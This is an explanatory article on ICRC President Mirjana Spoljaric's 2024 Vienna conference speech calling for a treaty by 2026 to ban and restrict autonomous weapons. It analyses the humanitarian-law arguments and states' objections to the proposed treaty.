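# ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric's 2024 Vienna speech on autonomous weapons

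## What was the Vienna conference, and what law was it about?

On 29 April 2024, Mirjana Spoljaric, President of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), addressed an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. In the speech, which the ICRC published as *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference* (2024), she called on governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour is unpredictable, and restrict the design and use of all others.

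The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that describes itself as neutral, impartial and independent. It has offices in over 90 countries, where it visits detainees, reconnects separated families and brings aid to people in war zones. It also promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought, which includes the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. Only states can make this law, but the ICRC publishes interpretations of it and proposes additions when it thinks the existing rules fall short. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Davison calls the organisation the "guardian" of IHL and says it does not recommend new rules lightly. Spoljaric is the ICRC's president, so her speech carried its official position.

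### What counts as an autonomous weapon

For the ICRC, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025, explains how such a weapon works. In order, the steps are:

1. A person activates the weapon.
2. Its sensors pick up signals from the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radar reflections.
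3. The weapon compares those signals with a target profile, a general pattern such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle.
4. If they match, the weapon applies force. Nobody confirms the target first.

The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know which particular object or person will set it off, or exactly when and where. Davison says the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user.

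A landmine fits this description. Its sensor may be just a pressure plate and its target profile just a minimum weight, but once someone has laid it, it "selects" whoever steps on it. Close-in weapon systems on warships also fit, since they detect and shoot at incoming missiles faster than a crew could. So do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target such as an enemy radar, then dive into it. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple rule-based software.

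The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, because an operator chooses what to hit. It also excludes weapons that navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that only recommends targets, as long as a human decides. This last distinction is less clear in practice. The ICRC warns that people under time pressure may approve a machine's recommendations without checking them, and treats this as a separate problem with separate remedies.

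The ICRC does not ask for a ban on every weapon that fits the definition, which would include the missile defences on warships. According to its position paper, militaries typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can step in. Mines are the big exception, because armies have used them with far fewer constraints. The harm to civilians led states to adopt a treaty in 1997 banning anti-personnel mines.

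### The rules on attacks

IHL has no general treaty on autonomous weapons, but its ordinary rules on attacks apply to them. The three most relevant rules here appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also counts them as customary law, which binds states that never joined the protocol.

**Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a utility truck, which can be a lawful target while enemy soldiers are using it. A similar truck full of fleeing civilians is not a lawful target, but a weapon whose target profile is the shape of a truck may strike either one.

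Under the legal test behind this example, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a warship is a military objective *by nature*, and its status rarely changes, but the truck is one only by *use*, so its status can change within the hour. A soldier can also stop being a lawful target within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to defend themselves.

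**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on a tank in an empty field may be lawful even if the same strike would be unlawful with the tank parked beside a crowded market. Proportionality is judged by the harm the attacker could reasonably foresee, including indirect harm, and not simply by the number of people killed.

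**Precautions in attack** are the steps that people who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians, including calling it off when circumstances change. For example, a crew supervising a ship's missile defences would have to suspend fire if a civilian aircraft strayed into range. Fencing off the area where a weapon is active also helps protect civilians.

All of these rules call for someone's judgement about a target in its circumstances. A person firing a rifle makes that judgement moments before the shot, but with an autonomous weapon the last human judgement may come at activation, which may be long before the strike. The ICRC concludes that users must satisfy themselves at activation that *every* strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. This conclusion depends partly on the ICRC's view that an "attack" by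 such a weapon begins at activation, a point on which lawyers disagree.

States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and the parties to the main weapons treaty in this field reaffirmed this in 2019. States have not settled whether to add anything to IHL.

### Why the discussion moved beyond Geneva

That treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties meet in Geneva. It consists of a short framework agreement and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or hazard, and any party can propose another protocol. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Protocol IV of 1995 banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. That makes the CCW a natural place to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and many of the states such a treaty would need are already parties. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128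 parties as of March 2025, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Iran, North Korea and Indonesia are among the states that have not joined.

Since 2017 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is a forum where states debate and draft text. By 2019 it had adopted eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies and that humans remain responsible. It made little progress after that, as Anja Dahlmann of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy noted at a webinar two weeks before the Vienna conference. VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024) summarises the webinar.

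The main obstacle was procedural, because CCW parties decide by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus exists when no state formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, since a state can dislike parts of a text and still let it pass, but it still allows a single state to block a decision.

In 2021, for example, a draft report of the expert group proposed a new mandate for 2022, to "negotiate an instrument". A small group of states used the consensus rule against the proposal, and it was removed on the last day of the meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference that December, the parties again failed to agree on negotiations and settled for ten more days of expert talks in 2022, according to Digital Watch's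 *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible, while The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, both campaign for a treaty, so their lists are not neutral. Still, all three blame the United States.

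The case for the consensus rule is that a treaty without the states that build the weapons might change little. Ebo and Prizeman credit the rule with helping to bring militarily significant states into the CCW, though they add that it has made substantive progress difficult. The UN General Assembly can decide by vote, and states have turned to it before when consensus failed. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text of the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

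In late 2023 Austria also submitted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly. It had 43 co-sponsors and won 164 votes at the committee stage, according to the ICRC. According to the assembly's record of the debate, one delegation called the draft one-sided for dwelling on the risks. The delegation argued that the expert group already included all the key states active in the field and balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests.

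The UN General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023. According to its voting record, 152 countries voted in favour, including the United States. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and 11 countries abstained, including China and Israel.

The resolution did not call for a treaty, which makes that last vote less surprising. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) stressed an "urgent need" to address the problem, in particular through the CCW's own expert group. In practice, it asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, invite views from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and report back at the next session. The resolution also gave all UN members, including those outside the CCW, a place to discuss the subject where no single state could veto a decision.

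### The conference

Austria's foreign ministry held its conference four months later, on 29 and 30 April 2024, in Vienna's Hofburg Palace. Its title was "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation". Austria counted over 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states, and called it the largest gathering so far on the issue. The conference followed regional ones in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

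The Vienna conference was held for discussion, not negotiation. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat responsible for disarmament, said at the webinar reported by VCDNP that Austria wanted a broader discussion than the expert group's mandate allowed, with more states and more of civil society. The organisers hoped to build political pressure for new rules. The chair would write a summary in place of an agreed final document, and Austria would send it to the Secretary-General as input for the report that resolution 78/241 had requested.

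Austria presented all this as building on the CCW's work, not competing with it. The chair of the expert group also spoke in Vienna and hoped such initiatives would boost the group's own efforts, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*. Some participants were more critical of the CCW. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called the CCW process "a dead end", as quoted in Klare (2024), *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*.

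Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists the speakers in order. The moderator, Verena Gleitsmann, gave a welcome, and Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, then opened the conference. He called this "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb, and warned that the time for preventive action was running out. A representative of the Holy See spoke next.

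Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the keynote. He was concerned about the targeting of people, and he did not think better technology would remove that concern. DailyAI quotes him as saying that weapons that could distinguish perfectly between humans would make it "significantly easier to carry out genocides". This differs from the concern about distinction above, which is that a weapon will hit the wrong person.

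Spoljaric then sat on the first high-level panel, titled "Humanity at a Crossroads with AWS: Are we losing human control?" Schallenberg and Tallinn joined her, as did Bangladesh's foreign minister, Hasan Mahmud, Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, and Eivind Vad Petersson, a state secretary at Norway's foreign ministry. None of the governments on the panel was among those that Human Rights Watch had accused of blocking talks in 2021.

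A second high-level panel, on how to move forward, included Aguirre and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Four expert panels covered the technology, human control under the law, the ethics of algorithms, and how these weapons might affect relations between people and machines more generally. The ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Dröge, spoke on the legal panel.

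More than fifty delegations also made statements, including China, Russia and the United States. India and Israel do not appear on Reaching Critical Will's list. According to Klare, most of the states represented supported negotiating a binding treaty. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still regarded the CCW, which operates by consensus, as the right place to continue talks.

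## What did Spoljaric say and ask for?

The published speech is about 600 words long. The ICRC dated its web version 3 May 2024, four days after the panel. Most of the text leads up to the demand for a treaty, and Spoljaric gave each argument a few sentences at most.

### The arguments, in order

Spoljaric began with allegations that autonomous weapons were being used in current conflicts. She did not name any conflict or weapon, and acknowledged that the reports "are difficult to verify definitively". But she thought they showed a disturbing trend towards more complex technology and looser limits on its use, so she wanted governments to act fast.

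Spoljaric said that the technology for autonomous weapons exists and that both states and armed groups can get it. She added that some weapons could end up with people who would use them to violate IHL, and concluded that the threat concerns every state.

Her main worry was a loss of control over the use of force. War is already messy, and weapons that "fire themselves" in response to sensor data make it less predictable, which creates new dangers for combatants and civilians.

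Spoljaric said autonomous weapons raise both legal and ethical problems. As a legal example, she cited proportionality, asking how a user can determine that an attack will not cause excessive harm to civilians without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, or where or when. On ethics, she said that leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software is dehumanising and undermines "our shared humanity".

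Spoljaric noted that every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions and must already ensure that its use of autonomous weapons complies with international humanitarian law (IHL). But IHL "is not static", she said, and states had adopted seven new IHL treaties in the previous three decades. In response to doubts about the value of a treaty that some military powers might refuse to join, she argued that those seven treaties save lives even though some states have not ratified them, and that they have influenced both government policy and the arms industry.

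Spoljaric then asked states to "negotiate, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" setting out what is banned and what is restricted. The 2026 date comes from *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, an appeal she and UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued in October 2023.

She ended by encouraging states, civil society, scientists, industry and academia to send the Secretary-General their views under resolution 78/241. The ICRC had already done so on 19 March 2024. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* contains much of the detail that the speech lacks.

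### What she said on the panel

Press reports contain at least two remarks that are not in the published text. One is in a wire story that Voice of Nigeria (*Austria Urges Global Action on AI Weapons*) and Shepparton News carried. Silicon UK quotes the same coverage and credits it to Reuters. In this story, Spoljaric told the panel that today's violence showed "moral failures in the face of the international community", and that she did not want such failures to accelerate because people had handed control over violence to "machines and algorithms". The story also quotes her on the importance of acting "very fast", which matches the published text almost word for word. She probably delivered all or part of the prepared speech and added to it.

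Her second remark, as reported in The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"*, was that responsibility and accountability for the use of force would be lost if weapons selected targets without human intervention. The article paraphrases her, so her exact words are uncertain, but the argument is familiar at the ICRC. Davison explains that investigators of a suspected war crime normally look to the person who fired the weapon and the commander who gave the order. He asks who would explain why an autonomous weapon had struck a civilian bus.

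Neither remark changes what Spoljaric asked for.

### The two bans

Spoljaric wanted the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target humans directly, ban unpredictable ones, and restrict the design and use of all others. She spent only a sentence or two on each part. The ICRC submission contains draft wording, under which both bans would apply "in all circumstances" and states could not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the banned weapons.

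The ban on **anti-personnel autonomous weapons** would cover any autonomous weapon meant to be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile represents people in some other way. The first part of this wording closely follows the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

In Vienna, Spoljaric justified the ban by saying that the ethical risks were "too stark" and the potential for harm to protected persons too high. Protected persons include civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC expands on both reasons in its submission. People can stop being lawful targets between a weapon's launch and its strike, and the ICRC argues that killing people by a machine process undermines the agency of the person who uses force and the dignity of the person it is used against.

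In a later Q&A, the ICRC gave a more practical reason for preferring a ban to conditions. Armies could in theory use some anti-personnel weapons lawfully, but experience with landmines suggests that they overwhelmingly do not. A flat prohibition is also easier for militaries to follow.

The word "directly" narrows this ban considerably. A weapon whose target profile is a tank is not an anti-personnel weapon under the draft, even though it may kill the crew. The ICRC (2021) had acknowledged that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but considered them most acute when people are the target. The ban would therefore stop armies from using autonomous weapons that fire when they detect a person, but machines could still cause deaths that no human had specifically chosen.

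The ban on **unpredictable autonomous weapons** depends on what the user can know. Under the draft wording, a user must be able to do both of the following:

1. Understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, and especially what will cause it to apply force.
2. Predict the weapon's effects in those circumstances and limit them as IHL requires.

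A weapon that fails either test would be illegal. The ICRC expects the ban to matter most for weapons that run on opaque AI, where the user cannot tell why the AI produces a given output. It also mentions software that keeps learning after an attack has begun, and swarms, whose members may interact in ways that nobody designed.

It is less clear how much machine learning this would rule out. Spoljaric said in Vienna that the world cannot allow "opaque machine learning algorithms" to control force in armed conflict. That could mean all machine learning, if all of it is considered opaque, or only the opaque kind. Guterres and Spoljaric took the broader view in 2023, when they called machine learning "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Davison is more tentative. He would include weapons that learn their targets during use, and "perhaps" all weapons controlled by machine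 learning. The ban drafted in the submission names no technology, so it could in principle allow a machine-learning weapon if the user could predict and explain what it would do. It could also rule out a simple weapon if someone used it in a place where they had no idea what might set it off.

### The restrictions on everything else

For all other autonomous weapons, Spoljaric asked only for "clear restrictions" on design and use. The ICRC submission lists what these should include:

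- **Types of target.** The weapon may attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and incoming missiles.
- **Place, time and situation.** Users must limit where and for how long the weapon operates, and in what situations, partly to keep it away from concentrations of civilians.
- **Scale.** There must be a cap on the number of times the weapon can apply force.
- **Human supervision.** As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, and to step in and switch it off in time.
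- **A way to end the attack.** If nobody can switch the weapon off in time, it must have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. It must also have a back-up that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs out.

An example helps explain the first restriction. Suppose an army requisitions a city bus one morning to take soldiers to the front. While the bus carries them, it may be a military objective by use, and an enemy commander might lawfully attack it. The commander activates an autonomous weapon whose target profile is the shape and heat signature of that model of bus. By noon the soldiers have got off and the bus is back on its normal route, full of passengers. It is no longer a military objective, but its shape and heat signature have not changed, so the weapon strikes it.

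Better sensors would not necessarily help, because the bus's use changed but its appearance did not. A tank's status as a target rarely changes this way, but the ICRC position paper of October 2025 gives the example of a requisitioned civilian vehicle, which is a target only while its military use lasts.

Limiting targets to military objectives by nature is not enough, though. The ICRC warned in 2021 that a civilian bus might trigger a weapon whose target profile is meant for military personnel carriers. A real personnel carrier may also be driving past civilians when the weapon detects it. The other restrictions deal with these cases. If the weapon is active for ten minutes in a fenced-off area, circumstances have little time to change and no buses should be present. A supervisor who sees one anyway can call off the attack.

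The restrictions apply to how a weapon is used as well as how it is built. Many weapons have both an autonomous mode and one in which an operator picks the target, and the submission suggests that states could exempt the second mode. It also proposes that the treaty should bind armed groups in civil wars on its members' territory. The ICRC thought the treaty might need a system for verifying compliance, but it did not want negotiations to stall over this and noted that states had adopted many weapons bans without one.

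Spoljaric did not call for a ban on all autonomous weapons. The submission says that existing IHL does not prohibit all of them in all circumstances, and the restrictions would make little sense if the treaty banned them all. An army could still send a loitering munition after an enemy radar, for example, if it met the conditions on area, time and supervision. The ICRC has kept to this position. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the aim as preventing the use of "the most unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

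### Where the demand came from

Hardly any of this was new in April 2024. The ICRC had been urging states to agree on limits since 2015, but for several years it left open whether these should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May 2021 it recommended legally binding rules, including the two bans and the restrictions. It set no deadline at that time, asking only for limits "in a timely manner". It also welcomed political declarations and technical standards as a complement to new law.

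Spoljaric argued for a treaty at a conference in Luxembourg on 26 April 2023, a year before her Vienna speech. Spoljaric (2023) compared autonomous weapons to anti-personnel landmines, and added that with a mobile weapon the user may not even know where the strike will happen. She also warned that a software update or a change in doctrine could turn many remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones. She gave the example of loitering munitions. As far as the ICRC knew, human operators still chose the target for most of them, but some militaries and manufacturers intended to change that.

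The joint appeal with Guterres followed on 5 October 2023. In it, the UN's most senior official backed the ICRC's demand, and the two leaders set a deadline for the first time in this series of statements. They also added the argument that governments may be more willing to start a conflict if autonomous weapons seem to lower the risks to soldiers and civilians.

| Statement | Names both bans | Details the restrictions | Deadline |
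|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, May 2021 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Spoljaric, Luxembourg, April 2023 | No | No | None |
| Guterres and Spoljaric, October 2023 | Yes, but less precisely | Yes | Conclude negotiations by 2026 |
| Spoljaric, Vienna, April 2024 | Yes | No | "Negotiate, by 2026" |

The appeal was less precise about the targeting of people. Guterres and Spoljaric called such targeting "a moral line that we must not cross" and wanted international law to prohibit machines with the power to take lives without human involvement. Read literally, that wording could include an autonomous weapon that destroys a tank with its crew inside. In Vienna, Spoljaric returned to the narrower 2021 wording, which refers to weapons that target humans *directly*.

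The Vienna speech was new mainly in its setting. Spoljaric presented the ICRC's two proposed bans and the 2026 deadline together to a large international audience, while the UN was collecting views and shortly after the ICRC had supplied draft treaty language. She also opened with reports of actual use, whereas in Luxembourg she had mostly described what militaries might do next.

### Were talks to begin or end by 2026?

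In the joint appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric asked world leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026".

The wording in Vienna was looser than in the joint appeal. To "negotiate, by 2026" a treaty most naturally means to finish negotiating it by then, but it could also mean that talks should be under way. The first reading seems more likely because Spoljaric said that her call was "in line with" the joint appeal, and at the end of the speech she asked states to "negotiate and adopt" the treaty urgently. She gave no sign of relaxing the deadline. Neither text specifies whether "by 2026" means by the start or the end of that year.

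Others described the goal differently at the time. The headline of UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023) mentions only the launch of negotiations, "as soon as possible". In an interview at the Vienna conference, quoted in Weiss's *At the Crossroads*, Kmentt said that the challenge was to move from discussion to "actually negotiating a treaty", and that the Secretary-General wanted states "to do this by 2026". Kmentt's wording suggests that opening negotiations in 2026 might have been enough.

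Spoljaric's own emphasis later moved in the same direction. In *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), her statement to informal UN consultations on 12 May 2025, she recalled the joint appeal as a call to *launch* negotiations and left out the 2026 deadline for concluding them. By June 2026 the ICRC was asking states to start negotiating at that November's CCW review conference. In August she and Guterres said that talks "must begin now", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

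## Are the speech's arguments for new law sound?

Spoljaric supported her demand for new law with legal, ethical and practical claims. The ICRC has since developed the legal claims in its October 2025 position paper. Several governments that oppose a treaty explained their position in 2024 in response to the Secretary-General's request for views.

### Can users judge proportionality in advance?

Spoljaric asked how users can judge proportionality without knowing what, where or when a weapon will strike. Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search 100 square kilometres for an hour and dive into the first vehicle that matches its target profile. The harm depends on the place and the time, since a road may be empty at noon and crowded half an hour later. If the user treats each square kilometre as a separate place and each ten minutes as a separate time, there are 100 × 6 = 600 possible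 strikes to judge. If army trucks, aid trucks and buses all match the profile, there are 1,800. As a formula:

possible strikes = kinds of matching object × (area ÷ 1 km²) × (time ÷ 10 minutes)

| Search area | Search time | Kinds of matching object | Possible strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 60 minutes | 3 | 1,800 |
| 100 km² | 60 minutes | 1 | 600 |
| 100 km² | 10 minutes | 1 | 100 |
| 4 km² | 10 minutes | 1 | 4 |

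The number of strikes also matters. If two munitions search the larger area for an hour and each has 600 possible strikes, there are 360,000 possible combinations of strikes.

These figures are only illustrative, but the reasoning comes from the ICRC, which says users can meet their duty to assess every possible strike only under strict constraints that limit the number of outcomes. A commander would not go through all 600 cases one by one. In an empty desert, they are all alike. Elsewhere, the commander could look for the worst case, such as a strike on a tank passing a market at its busiest hour, and ask whether it would be lawful. Limits on area and time help mainly by removing the worst cases.

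One objection is that all attacks involve uncertainty, and the legal test is only about *expected* harm. The United States and six allies have proposed draft articles that take a similar approach. Under these articles, a commander must not use an autonomous weapon after assessing that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, but may rely on its autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence.

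The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose 6 of the 600 strikes would hit a tank beside a crowded market and would each kill 30 civilians, while the others would kill nobody. If all 600 are equally likely, the expected toll is 0.3 deaths, which a commander might accept to destroy a tank. The draft articles refer to harm from "the use of the weapon system", which could allow this averaging. Under the ICRC's approach, if those six strikes would be disproportionate, the commander must keep the weapon away from the market or not launch it.

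Whether the law requires the ICRC's approach is unsettled. Eleven states, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, say that military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC partly accepts this. In its view, an army that sends several munitions against radars to disable one air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of that larger aim. But the attack must have defined limits, and the advantage of one strike cannot be counted towards an unrelated strike.

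In answer to Spoljaric's question, users can judge proportionality if the area is small, the time is short and civilians are absent. The ICRC assumes this when it proposes to keep weapons used under those conditions legal. She makes a good argument for limits, but it does not show that judging proportionality is impossible.

### Is machine learning too unpredictable?

The ICRC argues that using a weapon controlled by opaque machine learning is "tantamount to blind firing", because nobody can understand, predict or explain what it does. If users do not know what will trigger the weapon, they cannot direct it at a military objective. The problem is worst if the software keeps learning after launch, because it then differs somewhat from the version engineers tested.

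Opponents of a ban answer that testing can contain the risk. According to the United States, its Defense Department tests autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, then monitors them for changes that could cause failures. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The United States also argues that the law should focus on how people use a weapon, whatever algorithm it contains, just as it does not distinguish between rockets that burn solid fuel and those that burn liquid fuel.

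Testing can reveal a lot about an opaque system. If a fixed system makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, even if they don't know how it works. But that result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones. The ICRC mentions hacking, spoofing and other deception, which make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

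The ICRC wants users to understand a weapon as well as trust its test results, and it draws a comparison with guided munitions. Someone who knows that a bomb follows a laser can predict, without testing it in smoke, that smoke might defeat it. Users of an opaque image classifier may have no such way to predict what would make it fail.

Legal review has a similar weakness. Additional Protocol I requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but a reviewer can do this only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable. The ICRC adds that states must repeat the review if learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. That is hardly practical for a weapon that learns during an attack. Russia opposes a mandatory common procedure and points out that the protocol does not prescribe how to conduct reviews or oblige states to publish them. Other states would therefore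 have to rely on Russia's own assurance that a weapon had passed.

The claim is strong for weapons that learn in use but weaker for a fixed model with a narrow task, such as recognising one type of warship in open sea. The ICRC sometimes overstates it. In its June 2026 advocacy paper, it wrote that integrating AI "exponentially increases unpredictability", but gave no measurement to support this.

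### Is it dehumanising to let machines kill?

Spoljaric's ethical claim does not depend on how often machines make mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality, and so should not hold the power of life and death over people. On this view, an autonomous weapon would wrong the people it killed even if it made no mistakes.

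Critics reply that human soldiers are often worse because they panic, get tired and take revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine with no need to protect itself could be more restrained. Russia says autonomous weapons can reduce errors that stem from an operator's mental or physical state. The United States argues that combining data from several sensors can improve identification, and that a commander with better information and weapons can wait longer before striking, which leaves more time to protect civilians. It adds that if a technology protects civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining.

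In its June 2026 paper, the ICRC answered that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning about promises of clean war, but it does not settle the matter, because civilian deaths also depend on where armies fight and what their commanders permit, and nobody knows how the same wars would have gone with cruder weapons. The American and Russian submissions also lack casualty data and describe only what the technology could do.

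Precision also offers less protection when the targets are people rather than tanks, because a weapon can hit exactly where it aims and still hit someone it should have spared. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises their hands, which to a sensor may look much like a soldier shouldering a weapon to fire. Even human conventions are ambiguous, since Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC warns that sending out large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, and ordering that there be none is a war crime.

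Russia's list of human failings also includes the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". These can lead a soldier to commit atrocities or to refuse to commit them. A machine does neither of its own accord, so a lawful commander can rely on it more than on a soldier, but a criminal commander can do more harm with it.

The dignity argument also has a problem, because artillery crews routinely kill people they never see, and it is hard to say why death by a shell is more dignified than death by a sensor-triggered weapon. One possible answer is that someone chose to fire the shell at that place and time, but this is a difference of degree. Russia concludes that principles of humanity and public conscience cannot justify a ban on their own. For anti-personnel weapons, they do not have to, because the difficulty of recognising surrender is also a legal reason for a ban. The ethical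 argument is much weaker for weapons that attack radars or missiles, and the American argument about precision is strongest for those weapons.

### Is existing law enough?

The governments that oppose new rules say existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The United States says IHL already provides the applicable prohibitions and regulations. In its view, IHL does not forbid weapons that select their own targets, and may encourage them when they put civilians at less risk. The law's duties fall on people, so a weapon does not itself have to judge proportionality. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* states that there is "no gap" in how IHL applies to autonomy. Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or for adapting IHL, and calls talks on rules of behaviour premature.

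The ICRC partly agrees with them. It thinks that weapons with unpredictable effects are probably illegal already, so its proposed ban on them would largely restate existing law. It also thinks that rigorous legal reviews should already produce many of the limits it proposes. Other parts of its proposed treaty would add to existing law. IHL does not ban every anti-personnel autonomous weapon, and it lets armies attack a civilian truck while soldiers are using it, or a tank in a town if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The treaty would ban all anti-personnel autonomous weapons and forbid using other autonomous weapons for either of those attacks.

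The ICRC also answers that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that a treaty would settle this. The submissions show that disagreement. The United Kingdom says human involvement must result in "meaningful human control". The United States avoids that term in its own policies and says a focus on control would obscure the real issues. Russia calls the concept inappropriate and politicising. Its proposed definition covers only fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance", which could exclude loitering munitions. All three governments consider existing law adequate, but they disagree about which weapons are at issue and what control people must have over them.

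Some of this disagreement could be resolved without a treaty, and the American draft articles are an attempt to do so, but such texts tend to leave the disputed points open. At the expert group's final session in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted references to control and human judgement only on the understanding that they set no standards beyond existing IHL. The dispute then extended to the design of any new instrument. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes draft wording from that November under which a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" the law and add rules only "where necessary".

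Accountability, which Spoljaric raised on the panel, is a harder issue for both sides. All three governments say that people remain responsible, and the United States adds that a weapon's logs could help investigators. But a war-crimes conviction generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind, and a commander who reasonably expected a weapon to hit tanks may not have had that state of mind if it hit a bus instead. The state could still be liable even if no individual were.

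### Do treaties work if major powers stay out?

Spoljaric did not list the "seven new IHL treaties" that she called effective. States adopted seven treaties on weapons between 1995 and 2017, and these are probably the ones she meant:

- the CCW protocols on blinding lasers (1995), mines and booby traps (as amended in 1996) and explosive remnants of war (2003)
- the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017)
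- the Arms Trade Treaty (2013)

Other counts are possible, since states also adopted IHL treaties on other subjects, such as a 1999 protocol on cultural property. But if this list is right, "effective" is an overstatement. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and the ICRC itself acknowledges a lack of progress in nuclear disarmament.

The mine ban is the best evidence for her claim. The ICRC credits it with a vast decrease in victims, although China, India, Russia and the United States never joined. The cluster-munition ban also seems to have influenced companies in countries that haven't joined, as she said such treaties do. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, partly because of the political climate.

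But Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. None of the three belongs to the treaty banning them. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave that treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine, which also belongs to the mine ban treaty, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, but other members said the treaty does not allow this.

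All of this except the use of cluster munitions happened after the speech, and it supports an old objection. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the American fear that a treaty on autonomous weapons would constrain only the countries that comply. The Baltic states and Finland decided that a ban Russia had not joined put them at this disadvantage. Important military powers are also likely to stay out of a new treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were opposed or undecided.

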